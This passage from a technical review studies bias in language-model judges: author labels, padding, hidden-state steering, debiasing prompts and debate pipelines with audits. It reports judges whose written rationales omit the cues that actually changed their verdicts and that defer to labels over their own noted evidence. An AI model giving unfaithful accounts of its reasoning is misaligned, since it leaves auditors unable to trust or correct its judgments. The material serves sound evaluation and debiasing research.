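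The table shows how often each judge chose the summary labeled "LLM", first without the labels and then with them.

| Judge | Direct | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 7% |
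| Zephyr 7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5% → 5% |

The labels raised these shares by 55 to 71 points with structured reasoning and by 29 to 49 points with the direct prompt. Tapwal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a list of criteria gives the judge more ways to justify the labeled summary, because the judge doesn't have to commit to its evidence in advance.

Some of the difference comes from the judges' starting rates. Judges with the direct prompt never returned a tie, so they started near 50% and could gain only about 50 points. Three of them reached 100%. With structured reasoning, the judges called 71% to 84% of the unlabeled pairs ties, which left much more room for an increase. Once the pairs were labeled, every judge except Qwen chose the "LLM" summary less often with structured reasoning than without it.

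Two further tests give better evidence that structured reasoning can make a judge easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Verdicts moved towards the altered summary by 4 to 11 points with the direct prompt and by 8 to 14 with structured reasoning, and neither shift was near its limit. The suggested explanation is plausible here, since padding can look like completeness and a confident tone like fluency.

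It isn't clear how much structured reasoning took place, though. The paper describes notes and scores that come before the verdict, but the published prompt has no place for them and requires the verdict before the explanation.

A bigger problem with the label results is that, in the published counts, judges usually chose the same summary after the labels were swapped. If they were following the word "LLM", their choices should have moved to the other summary. Judges with the direct prompt still chose the original summary in 75% to 100% of pairs, and those with structured reasoning did so in 65% to 90%. Another table gives a different pattern for the same condition. Either the paper records the swap incorrectly, or something other than the label's meaning moved the verdicts. Placebo badges also caused large shifts, with Qwen moving in the opposite direction from the other judges. The experiment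 therefore shows that adding labels can turn ties into preferences, but not that the judges believed what the labels claimed.

When the two summaries were identical, the judges returned a tie about 98% of the time despite the labels. Labels may affect the verdict only when the texts differ at least slightly. That would fit judges using differences between the texts to justify a verdict influenced by the label, but the ties may also have occurred because identical texts are easy to recognize.

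Tapwal and colleagues also showed judges the swapped labels first and then revealed the true ones. With the direct and structured prompts, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Anchoring on a first impression should have made them more reluctant to change. But the study didn't test judges who were simply asked to answer again, and some models may change their answer whenever someone asks them to reconsider.

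### Changing the judge's internal state

A judge's verdict and rationale are both outputs, so neither directly shows how the judge reached the verdict. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states of three open models. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. As judges, the models scored each answer from 1 to 10 with no cue, with a favorable cue and with an unfavorable one. For example, a prefix could attribute the answer to GPT-4 or to the much older and weaker GPT-2.

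For each kind of cue, Xu and colleagues took cases where the cue had clearly changed the score and measured how the hidden state had changed as well. This gave them a typical direction of change, $\vec v$. They could then alter the hidden state $\vec h$ at one layer while the judge was scoring:

$$\vec h' = \vec h + \alpha \vec v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. In tests of three unfavorable cues, adding the direction lowered the scores of answers without a cue, much as the cue would have. Subtracting it for answers with the cue brought their scores nearly back to the original. A random change of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

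The direction for a different kind of cue had less than half the effect of the correct one, but still about three to four times the effect of a random change. The judge therefore seems to process different cues in partly overlapping ways.

The hidden states also helped predict which cues would lower a score. Xu and colleagues' predictor reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks they had not used to build it, compared with about 0.63 for a language model given only the text. AUC is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen affected case above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance.

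These experiments show that changing the hidden state can change the score, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show that the judge normally reacts to a cue only through this direction. They also don't show whether the direction represents something like "a weak model wrote this", which would support the evidence explanation, or something closer to a learned habit of marking down anything with a low-status label. Comparing the direction with the change that a genuinely worse answer produces in the hidden state might help distinguish these possibilities. In the main experiments, judges also gave scores without written reasoning, so the results can't explain why rationales omit cues.

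### Why unfavorable cues had more effect

Unfavorable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points across seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Favorable cues raised scores by an average of only 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two kinds that lowered them. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the nine benchmarks.

| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
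|---|---|---|
| Claimed model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Other reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Claims about revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that judges start from a default score and lower it for bad signs more readily than they raise it for good ones. The imbalance remained when a stricter prompt lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, which ruled out the possibility that scores were already too high to rise. But tone and claims about revision don't fit the pattern, because their favorable versions had the larger effect.

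The two versions of a cue may also differ in how much information they give the judge. All the original answers came from capable models, so the label "GPT-4" may only confirm what the judge would have assumed, while "GPT-2" is unexpected. If the judge uses labels as evidence, the unexpected label should have more effect.

Another possibility is that adding a note lowers the score whatever the note claims. Suppose the note itself costs $c$ points and its claim moves the score up or down by $x$. For other reviewers' opinions, that gives

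$$x - c = -0.46, \qquad -x - c = -1.56$$

so $c = 1.01$ and $x = 0.55$. On this reading, praise and criticism matter equally, and the whole imbalance comes from the presence of the note. A neutral note would test this, but the design has only favorable and unfavorable ones.

### Ruling against their own notes

Brown and colleagues' judges sometimes worked out the right answer but then gave the expert's verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar gap in fact-checking, where the prompt had no expert or author label. The judges could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a concern about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges labelled it "refuted"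 with an average confidence of 0.96.

In one test, each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim. It then received its own list, along with the original evidence, and gave a verdict. The table covers 150 claims that the dataset labels "conflicting".

| Judge | One-sided verdicts | Judge had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
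| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

When a judge ruled against evidence it had listed, the median number of opposing items was two. A judge can list a weak objection and reasonably decide that stronger evidence outweighs it, so these verdicts aren't necessarily wrong, though judges had instructions not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side. But two reviewers who labeled 20 claims themselves agreed on only 10, so some of the dataset's "conflicting" labels may be debatable.

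Xu also tried to observe the decision directly by recording the probability that gpt-oss-120b gave to each verdict word. In all 279 usable replies, the chosen word had a probability of at least 0.99998. The reasoning came before the verdict in this format, so the decision was already settled by the time the model reached that word. An explanation that comes first can affect the verdict, but this order doesn't show when the judge reached its decision.

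### What training can do to a judge

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that LLM judges sometimes give a high score even when their reasoning mentions a flaw. They had 15 models rate how persuasive short arguments were, and some of the prompts included an instruction to set aside whether the model agreed. In one example, the sentence "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6 out of 7. Human raters gave it 1 because it contains no argument. When the researchers examined the reasoning behind high scores for unsupported claims like this, they found that it mentioned the missing evidence in 88% of cases.

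A judge might find a statement persuasive because it is true rather than because the judge believes it. To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Soriel Anvik, a person who does not exist. The model's rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on 836 documents criticizing Anvik raised its rating for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples, and the reported average changes were between 1 and 1.8 points. The model had no truth about Anvik to recognize, so its training must have caused the changes.

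Ordinary training can also strengthen the bias. Tulu 3 is a model with publicly available versions from each stage of training. After it had learned from example answers, correct statements scored 2.44 points higher than the misinformation they contradicted. The gap grew to 3.29 points after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was 3.14 after a final stage.

This makes it plausible that training also teaches judges to favor experts or famous models, but the experiment changed beliefs about a person and did not test author labels. A closer test would train a judge on documents about a fictional model's excellent record, then put that model's name on other answers. Favoring the name after finding a decisive error in the answer would suggest deference, though favoring it when two answers are hard to compare could be a reasonable use of evidence.

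Swapping only the label can show that it caused a verdict to change, but not which of these processes was responsible. Most of the judge models in the label experiments are also old. *The Judge Who Never Admits* used models from 2024 and 2025, so its acknowledgment rates may not hold for newer ones.

### What an audit of rationales can find

Someone who audits a judge by reading its rationales could miss even a very large bias. Changing the dates on the stories reversed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, but none of its 200 rationales mentioned a date.

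Mentions of a label can also mislead an auditor. Qwen3 235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on the factual questions, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. On the stories, it favored "human" over "LLM" by 25 points and never mentioned either label. An auditor who searched the rationales for labels would have investigated ethnicity and missed the preference for human authors.

Comparing rationales from before and after a label swap could reveal more. If the judge favors thoroughness when Answer 2 has the label and brevity when Answer 1 has it, the change of standard is suspicious even if neither rationale mentions the label. Measuring such changes automatically is harder. Tapwal and colleagues report that, for pairs whose verdict stayed the same, rationales changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on their scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity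 of −0.5, which is implausibly low for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts.

Auditors can also check whether a rationale supports its own verdict. If a judge writes that an argument has no evidence and then scores it 6 out of 7, the verdict is worth reviewing, whatever the cause. But a judge that picks the labeled list of stress tips and then cites its real strengths would pass this check. The auditor would have to move the label and run the judge again to find out whether the label determined that verdict.

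## Which designs reduce the bias

The simplest way to remove bias caused by a label is to keep the label out of the judge's prompt. Moving the label and running the judge again can expose the bias but doesn't remove it. Even without the label, a forceful advocate or an invented expert can still slant the verdict, so each source of bias needs its own remedy.

| What slants the verdict | Remedy | Extra cost per case |
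|---|---|---|
| Labels on answers, titles on agents | Remove them before the judge reads anything | Usually none |
| The debate as a whole | Record a blind verdict first | One call per order |
| Unequal advocates | Use the same model, instructions and word limit | None |
| Order of answers or speakers | Run both orders | Twice the calls |
| Invented authorities | Require a source that the system can check | One check per claim |

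### Removing names and titles

Deleting a label removes its direct effect, so the label experiments also show how much bias blinding can remove. For Chae and colleagues' judges, blinding would remove an average scoring gap of 0.43 points between the labels "your own" and "another language model".

Hiding identities also helps agents that discuss an answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had agents reread their own last answer alongside a peer's before answering again. When the two answers differed, they measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their model, the gap between these rates is

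$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total belief}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agent's earlier belief in each answer, and $w$ is the extra weight that answer gets, which may depend on whether the answer is labeled as the agent's own or a peer's. Without labels, the two weights should be equal. If the agents are copies of one model, the difference in belief should also average out, leaving a gap near zero. Removing the labels reduced the gap from 0.608 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This required no retraining or extra model calls, but a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean more accurate answers.

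Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, apply the same idea to the judge. Their agents debate questions with no agreed answer, each arguing from an assigned persona's worldview. The adjudicator can't see the personas, which is meant to make its verdicts depend on the arguments rather than on who made them. Their main experiments don't compare adjudicators with and without access to the personas, so they don't measure the effect of hiding them.

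Those experiments do show how much the scoring criteria matter even when the personas are hidden. In debates about free will, an Empiricist did better than a Supernaturalist when the adjudicator scored arguments on logic alone or on logic and ethics together, but worse when it scored them on ethics alone. The same model, o4-mini, played every role.

Removing names can't hide an author's style, and Ansari and colleagues' judges favored their own answers even when the answers were unlabeled. An advocate can also reveal the source by writing that "the flagship model's answer" is better, so the system has to remove identifying references from the arguments as well as the answers.

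### Telling the judge to ignore a cue

Some cues, such as citations, are part of the answer, so deleting them would change the text being judged. The simplest alternative is to put a warning in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking the judge to critique its own verdict for bias and then reconsider. It also tested RBD-8B, a separate model trained to detect bias. In 500 pairs of answers, the wrong answer contained invented citations and the right one had none. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

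| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges and needed no extra calls. For Claude, it corrected 62 of 106 errors, compared with 28 for self-critique. The self-critique typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labeled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

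Self-critique was more dependable across the study's seven biases, improving on the standard prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. A warning about position bias made Claude slightly less consistent when the answers switched places (85.6%, down from 87.4%).

Because the citation test always put the citations on the wrong answer, a judge that distrusted every cited answer would score perfectly. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges can be biased against citations, so the warning also needs testing with citations on the right answer.

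Stronger instructions can also make a judge miss real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested five increasingly strict prompts telling the judge to ignore citations and source labels. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the cited answer left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two human annotators agreed that the uncited answer was better in 91 of the pairs.

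Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer every time with the plain prompt, 71.5% of the time when told to put correctness first, and 11% of the time with the strictest prompt. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 100% to 2%. Nearly all the verdicts that changed became ties. The strictest prompt was a stress test that pushed judges towards ties, so Claude's drop to 71.5% is more relevant to ordinary use.

The instructions did remove the bias. In another set, where the uncited answer was only slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 went from choosing the cited answer 50.5% of the time to never choosing it. Judges also remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. A developer who tested only for citation bias and obvious errors would conclude that the strict prompt worked.

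### Recording a verdict before the debate

A blind verdict recorded before the debate shows when the arguments have swayed the judge, though it doesn't prevent this. It should come from a separate call, and the final judge shouldn't see it. Otherwise it becomes another outside verdict that the judge may simply follow.

Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference takes a related approach, fixing the judge's evidence in advance. With this method, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts when the true labels replaced the swapped ones, far fewer than with the direct prompt. Padding or a more confident tone moved at most 2% of verdicts towards the altered summary.

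The method also returned ties for 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs. So many ties were reasonable here, because the same model had written both summaries to have the same content. But given Zhao and colleagues' results, the method needs testing on pairs where one summary is better.

### Equal advocates and both orders

Giving both advocates the same model, instructions and word limit takes no extra work. In Song and colleagues' experiment, essay scores stayed much closer to a single judge's with two neutral agents than with a strict and a lenient one. Even with equal instructions, an advocate has an advantage when it argues for the answer the model would give on its own. If the advocates are different models, each pair also needs a second debate with the sides swapped, so that the stronger model argues once for each answer.

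Judging each pair of answers in both orders corrects for a preference for the first or second position. Suppose the better answer has a lead of $d$ in log-odds and the first position adds $b$. The two orders then give $d+b$ and $d-b$, which average to $d$. If the judge gives only verdicts, not probabilities, a simple rule is to accept an answer that wins in both orders and otherwise call a tie. In Norman and colleagues' audit, this rule would have turned 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's MT-Bench verdicts and 18.9% of Qwen 3 8B's into ties. Swapping the order does not remove an advantage that stays with the answer, such as its length or a false label.

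### Unbiased critics and meta-judges

Ma and colleagues also tried to fix position bias by changing the critic with a method called PINE. PINE alters a language model's position embeddings, which encode where each word is, and its causal mask, which determines which other words the model can use to process each word. Both make the model sensitive to order. They applied PINE to Qwen1.5-32B and had the modified model debate two ordinary judges. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped.

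| Judge and test set | No debate | Copy of itself as critic | PINE critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, human preferences | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, human preferences | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The debate figures are for the third and last round. With PINE, consistency improved a little each round, whereas with ordinary critics it stayed low after the first. PINE therefore mostly prevented the harm from debate, with a small gain over no debate in three of the four comparisons. The critics also differ in their underlying model, so PINE may not explain the whole difference.

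PINE works only on models whose internals the developer can change, and Ma and colleagues tested it only against position bias. Three rounds with a critic take several model calls, while judging both orders without a debate takes two.

Meta-judges also reduced position bias in some cases. When GPT-4o-mini read verdicts from four models before giving its own, its consistency when positions were swapped rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the human-preference set. This setup takes five calls. Adding PINE's verdict to the pool made little difference, because the meta-judge didn't favor it over the others.

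A panel doesn't reliably remove the bias from a cue that all its members see. On the same set, DeepSeek-V3's consistency after a false claim about majority opinion was 68.8% when it judged alone and 63.8% when it chose among four verdicts.

### Tracing claims to a source

An advocate who claims that psychologists endorsed Answer 2 should have to give a source, and the system should delete the claim if it can't find the source. Khan and colleagues checked quotations in a similar way, but they used the check in both debate and consultancy, so its effect by itself is unknown. The LessWrong experiment with a real oracle also showed that a source can exist and still be irrelevant.

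In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) built the Active Provenance Gate, an automatic check for summaries written after a debate. They tested it on simulated crisis committees whose members argued over a fixed budget and received conflicting data.

1. **Record.** The system combines the transcript, the documents the agents retrieved and their private notes.
2. **Summary.** Gemini 3 Flash writes a summary of the debate.
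3. **Check.** Gemini 3.1 Pro decides whether the record supports each sentence.
4. **Repair.** If too few sentences pass, the first model rewrites the unsupported ones. After a limit of three tries, the system publishes a report on the disagreement instead.

The score that decides whether a summary passes is

$$\text{provenance fidelity} = \frac{\text{sentences the record supports}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

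and the threshold is 0.95. Repair raised the average score from 0.288 to 0.617 under severe conflict and from 0.183 to 0.586 under mild conflict. Even so, 75% and 60% of the summaries still failed. The scores came from the model that guided the repairs, so they may overstate the improvement.

The check depends on a capable checker. When Gemini 3 Flash checked summaries from the same model, it wrongly approved 85.6% of the unsound compromises. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same texts 0.300.

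Masłowski and Chudziak also showed debate records to 33 people, mostly students or graduates, along with an ordinary summary and the gate's output. In a case with no possible compromise, 75.8% considered the gate's report of disagreement more faithful to the evidence. Average trust was 3.27 out of 5 for that report and 2.45 for the ordinary summary (p = 0.004). Two-thirds found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic. In a second case, about allocating energy, people trusted the two about equally.

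The ordinary summarizer had no option to report that the agents disagreed, which made a false compromise more likely. Adding that option might achieve some of the same benefit with far fewer resources.

An LLM judge could use a similar gate to check whether the debate supports its rationale. But the gate would only confirm that a claim appears in the debate log, so it wouldn't catch an advocate's invented panel of psychologists. The judge would need a second check, outside the log, to find out whether the claim is true.

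### When outside information should change the verdict

The main objection to blinding is that it can hide information the judge needs. If one of two programs has failed a test, a judge that never learns this may choose the wrong one. The judge may also need to see citations when the task is to show where the evidence came from, though they may be irrelevant when only the final answer counts.

Zhao and colleagues separate the evidence from its presentation. One model call turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and anything it leaves unsupported, without source labels or citation formatting. A second call compares only these records. On the 100 pairs where strict instructions had produced many ties, five judges chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time, and the worse answer, which had citations, never won.

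The method used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call can also make mistakes. It does part of the judging by noting missing support, so the result doesn't show that the masked comparison alone caused the improvement.

The same approach could work for claims in a debate. Suppose an advocate writes, "A senior engineer at a leading lab confirmed that Program B is broken." The system asks the advocate for the finding behind the claim. The advocate might answer that Program B returns zero for an empty list when the specification requires an error. The system then runs Program B on an empty list and gives the judge the input, the result and the requirement, but not the engineer's title. If the advocate has no finding, the system doesn't pass the claim to the judge.

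An expert's opinion can still be useful even when no checkable finding supports it. A designer can leave the opinion out of the prompt and combine it with the judge's verdict afterwards. Suppose the judge is 70% sure of Answer A, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time prefers B. If their errors are unrelated, Bayes' rule, applied as for the oracle, gives a probability of about 63% that B is better.

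The reviewer's track record affects this result, but a grand title or the word "definitely" doesn't. For the calculation to be reliable, the developer needs to confirm that the opinion is genuine, know how often the reviewer has been right, and check that answers the judge gives 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

### A pipeline with 8.4 calls per case

The following pipeline combines these remedies to judge two answers. The pro agent argues for Answer 1, and the con agent argues against Answer 1 and for Answer 2.

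1. **Cleaning (no calls).** Software removes author names, model names and agent titles.
2. **Blind verdicts (two calls).** The judge compares the answers once in each order and may call a tie.
3. **Arguments (four calls).** For each order, the pro and con agents write one argument each. They use the same model, word limit and instructions, apart from the side they defend. The agent defending the first answer listed goes first.
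4. **Source check (no calls).** Software deletes claims of authority without a source it can open. Checking whether a source supports the claim would take a person or a further call.
5. **Final verdicts (two calls).** The judge reads the answers and arguments in each order, without the blind verdicts.
6. **Label-swap audit (four calls on a tenth of cases).** The judge repeats the final verdict with "flagship model" on one answer and "small model" on the other, then with the labels swapped. It does this in both orders, using the saved arguments.

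The average number of calls per case is

$$2 + 4 + 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 8.4$$

That makes 8,400 calls for 1,000 cases, compared with 2,000 for a blind judge that only reads both orders. If the instructions, question and answers total 800 words and each argument is 100, the models read about 7,200 words per case, nine times as many as in a single blind call. The price also depends on how much they write.

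Holding a debate only when the blind verdicts differ or tie would save most of these calls. If that happened in 15% of cases, the average would be $2 + 0.15 \times 6 + 0.4 = 3.3$ calls. But a debate could then never correct an error the judge made in both orders.

The audit is necessary even though the pipeline hides labels, because an advocate's hint or a telling phrase could still reveal the author. Reading the rationales can't replace the audit, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that they rarely mention such cues. But auditing 100 cases gives only a rough estimate. If 20 verdicts flip when the labels are swapped, 10 in each direction, the 95% interval for the verdict shift rate is about plus or minus 9 points. Detecting a smaller bias would require combining several batches.

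### Which disagreements need a human

| Blind verdicts | Final verdicts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | Same winner again | Accept |
| Same winner in both orders | The other answer wins both times | Human, unless a test can settle it |
| Tie, or winner changes with order | One answer wins both times | Accept if a checked fact decided it, otherwise human |
| Any | Tie, or winner changes with order | Call a tie, or ask a human if the case matters |

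The human should also see the answers without labels and ideally give a verdict before reading the arguments. If the winner follows the label in an audited case, that case needs human review too. If this happens often, the developer should find out why before using the rest of the verdicts.

For the stress tips, the blind judge might call a tie in both orders, then prefer Answer 2 both times after the debate because it lists eight measures instead of seven. Listing seven measures isn't an error, and the judge could already count them before the debate, so a human should decide or the tie should stand. If the con agent instead found that one of Answer 1's tips was dangerous, and a reliable source confirmed it, there would be a good reason to change the verdict.

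### When one blind judge is enough

Adding agents often brings small gains, and sometimes losses. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a single judge, a majority vote and a debate in which judges read one another's answers and revised their own. Across three benchmarks and four models, debate beat the vote in nine of twelve comparisons. The differences ranged from a gain of 4.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to a loss of 7.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, and many of the smaller differences were within the margin of error. The judges were not assigned positions, so the results may not apply to pro and con agents.

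A single blind judge, run in both orders, is the better choice when:

- it is already accurate, so that a debate has more correct verdicts to overturn than errors to fix;
- the agents are no better than the judge at finding mistakes;
- the answers differ mainly in taste, as the stress tips do, which leaves advocates little to compete on except persuasion;
- the verdicts only feed an average over many cases, and a mistake in any one of them matters little.

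If an automatic test can settle the question, the developer should run the test first. A judge is then needed only for qualities the test doesn't cover, such as whether the code is easy to read.
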